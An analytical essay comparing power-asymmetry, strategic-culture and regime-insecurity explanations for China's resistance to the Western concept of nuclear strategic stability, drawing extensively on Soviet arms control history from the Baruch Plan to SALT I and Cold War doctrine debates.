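# Why China and the United States do not share a concept of nuclear stability: weakness, strategic culture or regime insecurity

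## What strategic stability means, and three explanations of China's resistance to it

In Western usage, strategic stability is a condition in which neither of two nuclear rivals would gain by striking first in a crisis or by building more weapons. American strategists developed the idea during the Cold War, and it underlay the arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. American officials have long wanted China to accept it as the basis of US-China nuclear relations, but Chinese leaders have not done so.

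The disagreement matters more as China's arsenal grows. China tested its first nuclear device in 1964, kept its force small for decades, and is now expanding it quickly. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and China was never a party to it. *From declaration to feasibility* (European Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) reports that Washington and Moscow still carry out a range of risk-reduction measures from the Cold War, whereas Beijing has barely any such agreements with Washington.

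Writers explain China's resistance in three main ways. In the power-asymmetry explanation, China resists because it is the weaker nuclear power and would stop resisting if the gap closed. In the strategic-culture explanation, it resists because of inherited or institutional Chinese ideas about force and security, which would outlast the gap. In the regime-insecurity explanation, Chinese leaders fear threats to Communist Party rule more than they fear nuclear risks, and see the two as linked.

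### Second strikes and the fear of being disarmed

A first strike is an attack that aims to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. A country has a second-strike capability if it could still retaliate with devastating effect after such an attack.

Suppose two farmers have quarrelled over a boundary, and each keeps his only shotgun in an unlocked shed. Neither wants a fight, but each knows the other could take his gun at night, and each suspects the other has the same fear. The safest course may then be to take the neighbour's gun first. If both men keep their guns locked in their bedrooms, neither has a reason to try.

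In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two rational players could fall into this trap even if they fully understood it. He examined how a small initial chance of attack might grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side's fear increases the other's. American strategists concluded that a country should protect its own weapons, for instance in submarines or underground silos, and should also want its rival's weapons to be safe, because a rival that does not fear losing them has less reason to fire early.

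Two sides are mutually vulnerable when each can retaliate and neither can prevent the other from doing so. This supports two kinds of stability. Crisis stability exists when neither side sees an advantage in striking first, even in a tense moment. Arms race stability exists when neither side thinks more weapons would improve its position. Linton Brooks, an American ambassador who wrote a background paper for Schoff and Li's *A Precarious Triangle* (2017), uses "crisis stability" only for the absence of any incentive to use force at all, and "first strike stability" for the absence of any incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Most writers don't make this distinction. Below, "nuclear stability" means only crisis stability and arms race stability together.

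Schelling pointed out in *The strategy of conflict* that worry about surprise attack can be a reason for a treaty to allow more missiles rather than fewer. In an invented example, a country needs 50 missiles to survive an attack if it is to retaliate, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country owns 100 missiles, an attacker can reduce them to 50, on average, with 100 shots. If it owns 200, the attacker must fire at each of them twice, which takes 400 shots. If it owns 400, the attacker must fire at each three times, which takes 1,200 shots. The attacker therefore needs as many missiles as the defender in the first case, twice as many in the second and three times as many in the third. A low ceiling can be more dangerous than a high one because a small arsenal is easier to destroy. On this logic, a Chinese build-up does not by itself undermine stability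 in the Western sense, and up to a point it may strengthen it.

Missile defences that can shoot down only a few missiles would be nearly useless against a full attack, but they could matter after a first strike, when only a few missiles may remain to fire back. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment who wrote the Chinese background paper for Schoff and Li, cited an estimate that China had 45 to 53 intercontinental missiles in 2017. At the same invented odds as before, three shots at each of 48 missiles would leave six, which a handful of good interceptors might stop. Chinese experts have made this argument since the late 1990s, and it explains why they are alarmed by American systems that Washington describes as protection against North Korea.

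Americans are divided over whether Washington should accept mutual vulnerability with China, a policy question separate from the partly technical one of whether it exists. The American, Chinese and Japanese experts whom Schoff and Li brought together in 2017 mostly agreed that China could retaliate against the United States but disagreed on what to do about it. Japanese participants worried about the stability-instability paradox, in which two big powers feel sure that nuclear war will not happen, so one of them may feel freer to use conventional force against a smaller neighbour. American administrations have hesitated to tell Beijing explicitly that they accept vulnerability, for fear of unsettling allies. The United States has therefore been asking China to embrace strategic stability without fully affirming that the two countries are mutually vulnerable, which is the concept's central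 condition.

### One phrase with two meanings

Many Chinese nuclear experts largely accept the Western concept. Zhao wrote in 2017 that they encountered it in foreign writing on deterrence, found it useful and used it in their own research. Specialists in the defence industry, the military, the foreign ministry's institutes and the universities all published on it. They regard a secure second strike as the foundation of China's security. Some want to add to the concept. Li Bin and Nie Hongyi of Tsinghua University proposed adding two elements to crisis stability and arms race stability: the strength of the taboo on nuclear use, and mutual confidence and communication.

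Chinese scholars as a whole are less united. *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, a Brookings paper by a Chinese expert, describes two schools. The "reductionist" school, mostly technical and military specialists, uses the term strategic stability as Schelling's followers do, to mean low incentives to launch nuclear attacks or engage in an arms race. The "holistic" school uses it to mean comprehensive stability among nations, in which nuclear weapons are one factor among many. The holistic school has more influence among international relations scholars and foreign policy practitioners.

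China's political leaders also use "strategic stability" in the broad sense. According to Zhao's *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), they have never accepted the Western definition and use the phrase to mean the health of the whole US-China relationship, which requires above all that Washington accept China's political system and respect its "core interests". Zhao calls this political stability, a useful way to distinguish it from nuclear stability. However, he noted in 2017 that from the late 2000s some Chinese official documents did use the phrase in the narrow sense. The officials who drafted them were probably close to the expert community.

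The difference in meaning became clear in May 2026, when President Donald Trump visited Beijing and the two governments agreed to build "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi Jinping defined the phrase as cooperation, competition within limits, manageable differences and the expectation of peace, without mentioning nuclear weapons. The next day, according to the ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), Wang said the bottom line was that each side must respect the other's social system and development path, core interests and right to develop, and that both must abide by the three joint communiqués that have governed relations, including on Taiwan, since the 1970s.

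The White House used the same phrase in its own fact sheet. Trump told reporters on the flight home that he had raised "denuclearization" with Xi and had a very positive response (Davenport 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*), but Wang's account of the talks did not mention nuclear arms control. *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* (Liu 2026) compares the two governments' accounts and concludes that in Washington the phrase often implies risk reduction between rivals, while Beijing gives it a wider political meaning. Some Chinese scholars openly acknowledge the difference. Shen Yi of Fudan University says that the new formula extends the traditional concept beyond nuclear war, arms races and escalation to economics, technology and global governance (China Policy, *constructive strategic stability explained*).

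There is a case for the broad meaning. Nuclear war between China and the United States would most likely grow out of a conventional war, which would most likely grow out of a political dispute such as the one over Taiwan, so it makes some sense to begin with the dispute. Brooks himself found the narrow definition too narrow and preferred one that covers war of any kind. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations* reports that the Chinese scholar Da Wei thinks agreement on the broad phrase may be a first step out of a long deadlock, in which Washington wanted to settle specific issues and Beijing wanted to settle the relationship.

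The objection to the broad view of strategic stability is practical. An American at the 2017 workshop said that a concept stretched to cover all of international relations would never be reliable, and Brooks warned that it could become a synonym for foreign and military policy in general. A government that holds the broad view can also treat any dispute, whether over trade, arms sales or a visit, as a reason to postpone talks about missiles. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Redefines Stability as Non-Interference* goes further and interprets the Chinese usage as a demand for mutual non-interference. In either case, the appearance of "strategic stability" in two official documents is weak evidence that the governments agree.

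### Four things that convergence can mean

Convergence is the movement of two rivals toward a shared concept. People who claim to see it, or to see none, often have different things in mind, and much of the dispute over China goes away once these are separated:

- Endorsing a sentence. Leaders put their names to a shared statement about nuclear war or stability. This costs little and binds nobody to act.
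- Holding talks. Officials meet to discuss nuclear forces, doctrines or risks. Talks cost more, because they may reveal something and because a government can no longer offer them as a concession once they have begun.
- Accepting limits. A government commits itself, by treaty or public pledge, to cap its weapons or to follow set rules in handling them.
- Changing forces or doctrine. A government alters what it builds or how it plans to use it, in ways that make a first strike less tempting or a build-up less rewarding.

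The declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 shows the three powers converging in what they say about nuclear war, but not yet accepting limits. The leaders endorsed the sentence that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had made famous, "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They accepted no limits, though analysts at the European Council on Foreign Relations raised some as a distant possibility, and no government announced a change in its forces.

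A country need not adopt the four in order. China made its force harder to destroy by putting missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, as Western theorists would recommend, without signing any agreement. It also notified the United States and others before missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, while rebuffing calls for an agreement that would oblige it to do so. That practice lies somewhere between talk and limits, since Beijing can drop it at will.

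Changes in forces are the hardest to classify. A larger and better protected Chinese arsenal could strengthen crisis stability by making an American first strike hopeless, but weaken arms race stability by driving the United States to build more. Launch-under-attack, in which a country fires its missiles after an enemy launch but before the enemy's warheads destroy them, protects the power to retaliate but leaves only a few minutes to recognise a false alarm. Zhao reports Chinese interest in that posture. Both superpowers kept such options during the Cold War, so a Chinese move towards it could count as both an imitation of the West and a new danger.

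### Three explanations

The power-asymmetry explanation rests on the observation that stronger and weaker states see the same facts differently. Asano (2024) writes in *China's Nuclear Strategy (2)* that Americans start from their own superiority and see Chinese growth as disturbing the balance, whereas the Chinese start from a disadvantage and see American forces and missile defences as the threat to it. He finds this difference natural in a lopsided balance. Weakness also gives China reasons to avoid talks and limits. For years China protected its small force by not disclosing how many weapons it had, so that no attacker could be confident of having destroyed them all. Chinese experts call this quantitative ambiguity. The openness that American officials call stabilising would have removed that protection, and a cap might lock in China's inferiority. Chinese analysts in unofficial dialogues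 often told American participants, including Brooks, that strategic stability suited only nuclear equals. The Soviet Union also took longer than the United States to accept the concept, which encourages those who think China is going through the same stage.

This explanation is attractive because it ascribes nothing peculiar to China, but its use of "equal" is ambiguous. Parity may mean equal numbers of warheads or an equally secure second strike, which a country can have with far fewer warheads. Unless its defenders specify which they mean, they cannot say when Chinese resistance should end.

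The strategic-culture explanation emphasises the ideas of Chinese leaders and officers. Zhao noted in 2017 that ancient Chinese military writing did not deal with managing crises or escalation. Mao Zedong's revolutionary experience taught commanders to create as much uncertainty as possible in the enemy's mind, whereas Western strategists want to reduce the fog of war. It also taught them to fight only when sure of winning, which left little occasion to think about anything between victory and defeat. The Chinese habit of treating stability as a whole, nuclear weapons included, is also consistent with this explanation. On this view, Chinese negotiators would find the American agenda strange even if China had 5,000 warheads.

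Many Chinese experts learned the Western framework easily and used it, which is a problem for the strategic-culture explanation. Its defenders can reply that specialists at Tsinghua do not set policy, and that the institutions that do, above all the party leadership and the People's Liberation Army, learned different lessons. That reply is reasonable, but it shifts the explanation from Chinese culture at large to the culture of particular organisations, for which there is less evidence.

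The regime-insecurity explanation comes mainly from Zhao, who describes Xi and his colleagues as seeing the United States as an existential threat and regarding stability at home and abroad as linked. They expect a stronger arsenal to help get Washington to accept a peaceful relationship with China as it is. A discussion confined to launchers and warning times leaves out what they most want to secure. Wang Yi's bottom line in 2026, which put respect for each side's social system near the top of the list, is the kind of statement one would expect from such a leadership.

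But one would expect the same kind of statement from any Chinese government bargaining over Taiwan. Leaders before Xi also valued nuclear weapons for political reasons, yet did not feel the same need for a large force. Zhao describes insecurity and ambition working together, and outsiders may be unable to separate them.

These accounts overlap, and a person could accept all three to some degree, but they lead to different expectations in four situations. The entries below are inferences from the logic of each account, and a defender could soften any of them.

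| Situation | Power asymmetry | Strategic culture | Regime insecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nuclear gap narrows | China grows readier to talk, then to accept limits, as its second strike becomes secure | Little movement; official vocabulary may change while doctrine stays the same | No movement from this cause alone; leaders may use the larger arsenal to press for political acceptance |
| Political relations worsen | Little lasting effect unless the military balance also shifts | Little effect; resistance is about as strong in good years as in bad ones | Talks stop and resistance hardens; political reassurance eases it |
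| Issues with no bargaining stake | Cooperation comes fairly easily, since it exposes no weakness | Difficulty persists wherever the issue rests on unfamiliar ideas about crises and risk | Cooperation depends on the political climate and on whether the issue touches party control |
| Other weaker nuclear powers | They resist in similar ways, whatever their traditions or type of government | Their behaviour varies with their traditions | Insecure authoritarian governments resist; secure democracies do so much less |

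Nearly all nuclear issues involve a bargaining stake, because addressing them reveals information or constrains someone. Preventing accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use comes closest to an exception, because no government wants such use. Former American officials and experts from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-governmental organisation, met Chinese counterparts in Beijing to discuss prevention in November 2026 (NTI, 2026). A rule that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons may be another exception, and the Chinese expert writing for Brookings sees no major obstacle to agreement on it.

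Strategic stability is meaningful only between countries that might plausibly fight each other, so when comparing China with other weaker powers, the relevant evidence is how France and Britain behave toward Russia, not toward the United States. Both are likely to be reluctant to join the talks that the Shenzhen declaration foresees, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations. Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2026 that France would enlarge its arsenal, and North Korea shows no interest in slowing its own programme, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). France fits the power-asymmetry explanation rather well, and North Korea fits two of the three explanations.

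### Why the test is hard

The Soviet Union is the only weaker nuclear power that has caught up with the United States. A theory about what happens when the gap closes therefore rests on a single completed case, from a different period and political system. Apart from China, the other nuclear powers are either American allies or have arsenals so small that nobody expects them to catch up.

China's own record does little to separate the three explanations, because the suspected causes have mostly changed at the same time. In the years when China's arsenal began to grow quickly, relations with Washington deteriorated, Xi concentrated power, and the traditional nuclear experts lost influence. In January 2025 the United States also introduced a plan for much larger missile defences, the "Golden Dome". Almost anything Beijing did in this period therefore has several explanations, each sufficient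 on its own. In July 2024, for example, China broke off official talks on nuclear risk reduction, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Its leaders may have been unwilling to separate nuclear matters from the political relationship. It is equally possible that China, as the weaker party, was withholding the one thing the United States wanted from it, or that its officials were acting on their training to see stability as a whole.

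The United States and Russia still hold some 86 per cent of the world's nuclear warheads, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), and Beijing gives its much smaller arsenal as the reason for staying out of a treaty. China is plainly not at numerical parity, but the gap is less clear on other measures. The researchers at Perry World House already write of three nuclear "peers", with the word in quotation marks, while the Chinese expert writing for Brookings reports studies by Chinese scholars that found China's ability to retaliate still limited. A defender of the power-asymmetry explanation can therefore attribute every Chinese refusal to a gap that has not yet closed, which may be right but leaves the explanation untested until it does.

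Official statements do not settle which explanation is right, because they are also moves in a negotiation. A government that resists for political reasons has an incentive to cite its small arsenal, which sounds more reasonable abroad than a demand for deference. Periods when one possible cause changed and the others did not are more informative, and 2026 comes close to being one. Political relations warmed that year, and Xi repeated the new formula at the White House in September, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). China still had far fewer warheads than the United States, and Xi's hold on power at home did not loosen.

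## The Soviet Union as the weaker power, and what changed with parity, 1946–1991

The case for expecting China to change rests largely on the Soviet Union. For two decades the Soviet Union had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and turned down most American proposals to inspect or limit them. Once it had caught up in missiles, it signed the agreements that established strategic stability as a concept in diplomacy. Historians do not seriously dispute this sequence, but they disagree about what caused it and whether Soviet leaders ever believed in the concept that the agreements seemed to embody.

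### How the gap closed

The most widely used counts come from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. Its report *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1945-1996* (Norris and Cochran 1997) lists both countries' long-range forces year by year. Norris and Cochran warned that the Soviet figures were tentative because Moscow published almost nothing about its own forces.

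The table compares their counts of Soviet strategic warheads with American counts from *Historical Statistics of the United States*. The totals for all warheads, which include short-range battlefield weapons, come from CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, except those for 1950, which come from *Historical nuclear weapons stockpiles and nuclear tests by country*. A launcher is a missile silo or launch pad, a submarine missile tube or a long-range bomber. The 1962 launcher counts come from *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962*. The later ones are approximate because counts differ over which bombers to include.

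| Year | All warheads, US | All warheads, USSR | Strategic warheads, US | Strategic warheads, USSR | Launchers, US | Launchers, USSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | – | – | 264 | none |
| 1962 | 27,387 | 3,322 | 7,211 | 497 | 1,600 | 296 |
| 1969 | 27,342 | 10,538 | 9,147 | 2,036 | about 2,300 | about 1,400 |
| 1972 | 27,912 | 14,478 | about 12,400 | 2,550 | about 2,200 | about 2,200 |

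When Nikita Khrushchev tried to put missiles in Cuba in 1962, Soviet strategic forces were still far weaker than American ones. According to the figures in *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962*, the Cuban missiles gave Moscow a theoretical ability to destroy 80 to 85 per cent of American strategic weapons in a surprise attack. The United States would still have had at least 900 warheads, three times the 300 or so that the same source lists for the whole Soviet strategic force.

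When the Soviet Union signed the SALT I agreements in 1972, it had parity only in launchers. It had roughly as many as the United States, which still had nearly twice as many warheads of all kinds and almost five times as many strategic warheads. That strategic lead had grown slightly since 1969, because the United States had begun putting several independently aimed warheads, known as MIRVs, on each missile. The Soviet stockpile overtook the American one only in the late 1970s.

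The Soviet Union probably had a secure second strike before it reached numerical parity. In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that each country could already retaliate after absorbing an attack. Soviet commanders had reason to be less sure, because a force of equal size could still be easier to destroy. Norris and Cochran estimate that the Soviet Union kept only 15 to 20 per cent of its missile submarines at sea and none of its bombers on alert, whereas the United States kept about two-thirds of its operational strategic weapons on alert.

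### The refusals

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity. Its inspectors would move freely, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working.

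Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, wanted the reverse order, with governments banning and destroying atomic weapons first and organising controls later. He objected mainly on grounds of sovereignty, because the plan removed the veto and would let foreigners interfere in the Soviet economy. Moscow also called the plan a way to preserve the American monopoly. That complaint had some force, since the plan would have halted the Soviet programme before its first bomb while the Americans kept their weapons for a transition whose length they could influence. But Stalin had already ordered a crash programme, and he had reasons to keep inspectors out that had nothing to do with atomic weapons. Either Soviet weakness or the secrecy of the dictatorship could therefore explain the refusal.

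Dwight Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of July 1955 raised the same difficulty. He suggested that the two countries exchange plans of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Khrushchev told him it was a plot to spy on the Soviet Union. Premier Nikolai Bulganin later added that photographs would not reduce anyone's weapons and that the proposal left out American bases abroad. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that foreign inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was, which might have encouraged an attack. This is the best direct evidence for the power-asymmetry explanation, because it comes from the man who made the decision and is franker than what he said at the time. Chinese experts defend China's quantitative ambiguity with almost the same argument.

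The Soviet Union did accept some agreements while it was the weaker power. In 1963, with about one-seventh as many warheads as the United States, it signed the treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Both countries could still test underground, so the treaty did not lock the Soviet Union into second place, and it required no inspectors on Soviet soil. Moscow had resisted a complete ban partly because Washington wanted on-site inspections to enforce it. Its objections were therefore to inspection and to limits that might freeze the gap.

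By 1967 the subject was anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, and the Soviet Union was building one around Moscow. McNamara thought such systems self-defeating. If one country built enough interceptors to stop 100 warheads, its rival could build 100 more warheads. If each warhead cost less than the interceptors needed to stop it, the defender would have spent more money and be no safer.

Premier Alexei Kosygin had already heard this argument from the British in London that February. According to notes in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), he called it "obscurantism and misanthropy" and asked what kind of philosophy looked for the cheapest way to kill people. He said he fully understood that one side's defences stimulate the other's offence. He argued, however, that nuclear war would be neutralised if every country perfected its defences, and that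 if ABM development stopped, the money saved would go into offensive missiles.

Kosygin met President Lyndon Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June. Benjamin Read later summarised their exchanges on arms in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*. Johnson asked for a date for talks. Kosygin replied that offensive weapons were the underlying problem and that he would agree to talks only if they covered offence and defence together. McNamara said over lunch that he wanted to limit both, and Johnson said the same that afternoon. Kosygin said he was still shocked by McNamara's remark that offensive weapons were cheaper. The National Security Archive (2021) describes him as "bemused" by the lecture.

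Two days later he gave another reason. According to the interpreter's record, published in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he asked how the United States could cut military spending while it spent over $20 billion on the war in Vietnam, and said that talk of reducing budgets was academic while that war continued. He then turned to the Israeli occupation of Arab land. According to Read's summary, he wanted to discuss Vietnam and the Middle East before arms because both bore directly on the arms question.

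Kosygin did not mention Soviet inferiority, though he may have had it in mind. In 1967 the United States had about 9,600 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 1,500, so a freeze on both offence and defence would have fixed the American lead at more than six to one. That August Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, felt he had to assure his Soviet counterpart, Anatoly Dobrynin, that Washington was not trying to freeze an advantage. Dobrynin thought there had been a misunderstanding and hinted that the question had caused a long debate with the Soviet military.

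Kosygin's insistence on settling political disputes first closely resembles China's position in 2024, when Beijing cited arms sales to Taiwan as its reason for ending nuclear talks. The Soviet Union, then the weaker power, had no special tradition of holistic thinking but took the same position, which counts against treating it as distinctively Chinese. This doesn't show that either government was insincere.

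### Why Moscow agreed to limits in 1972

A year after Glassboro, in June 1968, Gromyko announced that the Soviet Union was ready to discuss limits on offensive and defensive weapons. The invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in Helsinki in November 1969. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the two SALT I agreements in Moscow. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors each. The five-year Interim Agreement froze launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. It allowed up to 710 submarine launchers for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, but did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on a missile.

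Rough parity is the simplest explanation of the change, and the timing fits. The Soviet Union had fewer ICBMs than the United States when Kosygin refused, about as many when the talks opened and nearly 50 percent more when Brezhnev signed. A freeze in 1967 would have locked in Soviet inferiority, whereas the 1972 freeze locked in a Soviet lead. Parity also changed American motives. The United States had wanted limits for years, but it now also had less chance of pulling ahead if it failed to get them. American officials preparing to defend the agreements admitted privately that the United States could not compete in numbers of offensive missiles until 1978, while the Soviet Union was in full production.

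Fear of American technology, rather than parity, explains why the Soviet position on missile defence reversed. In 1967 Kosygin rejected limits on ABMs alone. By the end of 1970 Soviet negotiators were proposing exactly that, and the Americans were insisting on including offensive missiles. In between, the United States had decided to deploy its own ABM system, and Gromyko made his announcement three days after the Senate voted to fund it. The Soviet system around Moscow was crude by comparison, and American MIRVs, first flight-tested in August 1968, could overwhelm it. An agreement on ABMs alone would end the competition in which the Soviet Union was likely to do worst and let it keep building offensive missiles, where it was doing best.

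Moscow accepted a limit on ABMs partly because it was still behind in that technology, which complicates the idea that weak powers refuse limits and equal powers accept them. A weaker power may welcome limits that constrain the stronger side's most worrying programme. By this reasoning, China should be more interested in limits on missile defence than in a cap on warheads.

Cost is a weaker explanation. Kosygin told Johnson at Glassboro that he was under great pressure to spend more on peaceful projects and that ministries kept asking him for money he could not give them. He still refused talks, so financial pressure alone was not enough. Cost may have made an ABM race look especially wasteful, but Soviet spending on offensive missiles continued after 1972.

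Détente, the relaxation of tension between the two blocs, is a more plausible cause. By 1972 Brezhnev wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders, Western trade and some insurance against Nixon's opening to China, whose troops had fought Soviet forces on the border in 1969. The Vietnam War was still under way, and on 8 May 1972 Nixon announced that the United States was mining the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, but Brezhnev still received him in Moscow two weeks later. The political condition that Kosygin had put first in 1967 mattered much less once Moscow had something to gain from an agreement.

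The Soviet leaders also wanted, and got, something broader than limits on missiles. In the Basic Principles, which the two leaders signed that week, both countries committed to base their relations on equality and non-interference, and agreed that their different social systems did not prevent normal relations. Wang Yi's bottom line of May 2026 was similar. Soviet leaders valued political acceptance as much as Chinese leaders do, and they accepted numerical limits in the same week, so a demand for political stability need not prevent an agreement on nuclear stability.

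Some scholars credit scientists with developing and spreading the ideas behind arms control. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argued that an American "epistemic community", a network of experts who shared causal beliefs and a policy aim, largely created the practice of nuclear arms control. Nobody had experience of nuclear war, so leaders depended on these experts' abstract models. American politicians adopted the experts' ideas, which then spread abroad. Adler presented this as a challenge to structural realism, the theory that states respond mainly to the distribution of power. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), described one way these ideas reached the Soviet Union. American and Soviet scientists met at the Pugwash conferences and in a smaller bilateral group, where Americans argued against ABMs to sceptical Soviet colleagues, some of whom later made the case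 to their own government. In his account, the influence of these contacts depended on the Soviet scientists' access to top leaders.

Kosygin's remarks in London in February 1967 are a problem for the strongest version of this view, because he already knew the case against ABMs and rejected it. He lacked a reason to act on it. Scientists may still have influenced the internal debate that Dobrynin described, by giving advocates of a treaty technical arguments to use against the military's. The treaty's preamble adopted the reasoning that Kosygin had called misanthropic, that limits on defences would help to curb the race in offensive arms. Parity and the fear of an ABM race can explain why Moscow wanted a treaty, and the scientists help explain the form it took.

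### Whether the doctrines converged

The ABM Treaty left both countries almost undefended against ballistic missiles, and the Soviet Union seemed to have accepted mutual vulnerability by signing it. In the late 1970s Americans argued bitterly over whether it had.

In 1976 the Harvard historian Richard Pipes led Team B, a group of outside experts that reviewed the CIA's estimates of Soviet strategy. The next year, in "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War", he argued that Moscow had never accepted the American view and that Soviet strategists regarded nuclear war as a continuation of politics that one side could win. Their doctrine, he wrote, had five elements: pre-emption, numerical superiority, attacks on enemy forces rather than cities, the combined use of all the armed services, and defence of the homeland. He attributed the difference partly to history, arguing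 that a country that had lost some 20 million people in the Second World War and survived would not think about catastrophe as Americans did. He also pointed out that generals made Soviet strategy, whereas civilians had invented America's. This was in effect a strategic-culture explanation, and Jack Snyder of the RAND Corporation coined that term the same year.

Raymond Garthoff, a diplomat who had served on the SALT I delegation, replied in "Mutual Deterrence and Strategic Arms Limitation in Soviet Policy" (1978). He drew on the Soviet General Staff's restricted journal and on what Soviet negotiators had said at the talks. He reported that at the start of SALT the Soviet delegation had said either country could retaliate with crushing force even if attacked first, so starting a war would amount to suicide. Garthoff distinguished Soviet policy, which aimed to prevent nuclear war, from military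 doctrine, which told officers how to fight one if prevention failed. The war-fighting texts Pipes had found were doctrine of the kind every army writes.

Each man relied on evidence that suited him. Officers are expected to plan for victory and negotiators to sound reasonable, so neither the military manuals nor the statements at Helsinki tell us much about what the Politburo expected. Marshal Andrei Grechko, the defence minister, recommended the ABM Treaty to the Soviet legislature in 1972 partly because it left research on missile defence unrestricted, which suggests he did not think his country ought to be vulnerable. Many observers outside government took Pipes's side. The Christian Science Monitor's *Deterring Nuclear War 2; The Soviet View*, a press account from 1980, concluded that the Soviet military had never accepted the West's basic premises about an agreed nuclear balance.

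Better evidence came after the Cold War. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment paid the contractor BDM to interview former Soviet officials, and *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995) presents the results. The interviewees included Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff, and General Andrian Danilevich, who had worked on its doctrine. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995) compares their testimony with American intelligence estimates from the period.

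The interviews favour Garthoff's view on whether nuclear war could be won. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that the high command understood how devastating nuclear war would be and believed that the use of nuclear weapons had to be avoided above all else. A Defence Ministry study in 1968 found that the Soviet Union could not win such a war even if it struck first. Danilevich also described an exercise in 1972, the year of the ABM Treaty, at which planners briefed the leadership on the effects of an American attack and asked Brezhnev to press a button that would launch missiles with dummy warheads. Danilevich recalled that Brezhnev was pale and trembling and asked Grechko to assure him that it really was an exercise.

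The interviews also partly support Pipes on the Western concept of stability. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the Soviet side accepted by the late 1960s that nuclear forces had a deterrent role. Officials understood this to mean keeping the Americans from thinking that they could attack safely, and from feeling secure enough to impose their will in Europe. Although these officials believed that nuclear war would be suicidal, they described wanting to keep the rival uneasy, whereas Schelling's followers wanted a rival to feel that its weapons were safe.

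The interviews also have ordinary weaknesses. The officials were speaking to Americans after the Soviet Union had lost the Cold War, about decisions made up to 25 years earlier. Those who had worked on weapons sometimes remembered things differently from those who had planned wars.

The forces the two countries built are harder evidence, and they do not suggest a settled belief in mutual vulnerability. Soviet strategic warheads rose from 2,550 in 1972 to about 10,000 in 1985, by Norris and Cochran's count, mainly because the Soviet Union put MIRVs on launchers whose number SALT I had frozen. Americans feared a "window of vulnerability" in which these missiles could destroy their ICBMs in a first strike. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) uses Soviet records to show that they could not. But the fear was real, and Podvig describes the American build-up of the early 1980s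 as largely a reaction to the Soviet programme.

Brendan Green and Austin Long's "The MAD Who Wasn't There" (2017) concludes from Warsaw Pact documents and post-Cold War testimony that Soviet leaders kept competing because they did not think mutual vulnerability was inescapable. They worried that American advances in accuracy, submarine tracking and missile defence might one day remove their ability to retaliate, and they thought that the nuclear balance had political effects. Green later extended this argument in *The Revolution that Failed* to attack the theory that large, secure arsenals make competition pointless. According to the reviewers in H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, he argues that nuclear stalemate is far more fragile than that theory assumes, so governments have rational grounds to seek an advantage.

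Green and Long's finding might show that the Soviet Union did not learn the Western concept of stability from parity, which would weaken the power-asymmetry explanation. Defenders of that explanation can answer that Soviet leaders never felt their second strike was as secure as the American one, so the condition for learning had not been met. The alert rates make that answer plausible. But it makes convergence depend on what leaders feel, which outsiders can't observe, and it would let China count as "weaker" for as long as the United States had better technology.

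American behaviour further complicates the comparison. The United States also improved its ability to destroy Soviet missiles after 1972, and in 1980 Jimmy Carter approved plans for fighting a prolonged nuclear war. Washington advocated mutual vulnerability more consistently than it applied it. If the two doctrines did come closer in the 1970s, it was partly because American planning came to resemble what Pipes had attributed to the Soviet Union.

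### Gorbachev and the cuts of 1987–1991

The United States and the Soviet Union had parity in launchers for some 15 years before either made deep cuts. In that time they signed SALT II (1979), which set equal ceilings, but the United States never ratified it. Even at parity, the Soviet Union walked out of negotiations in late 1983 after new American missiles arrived in Western Europe.

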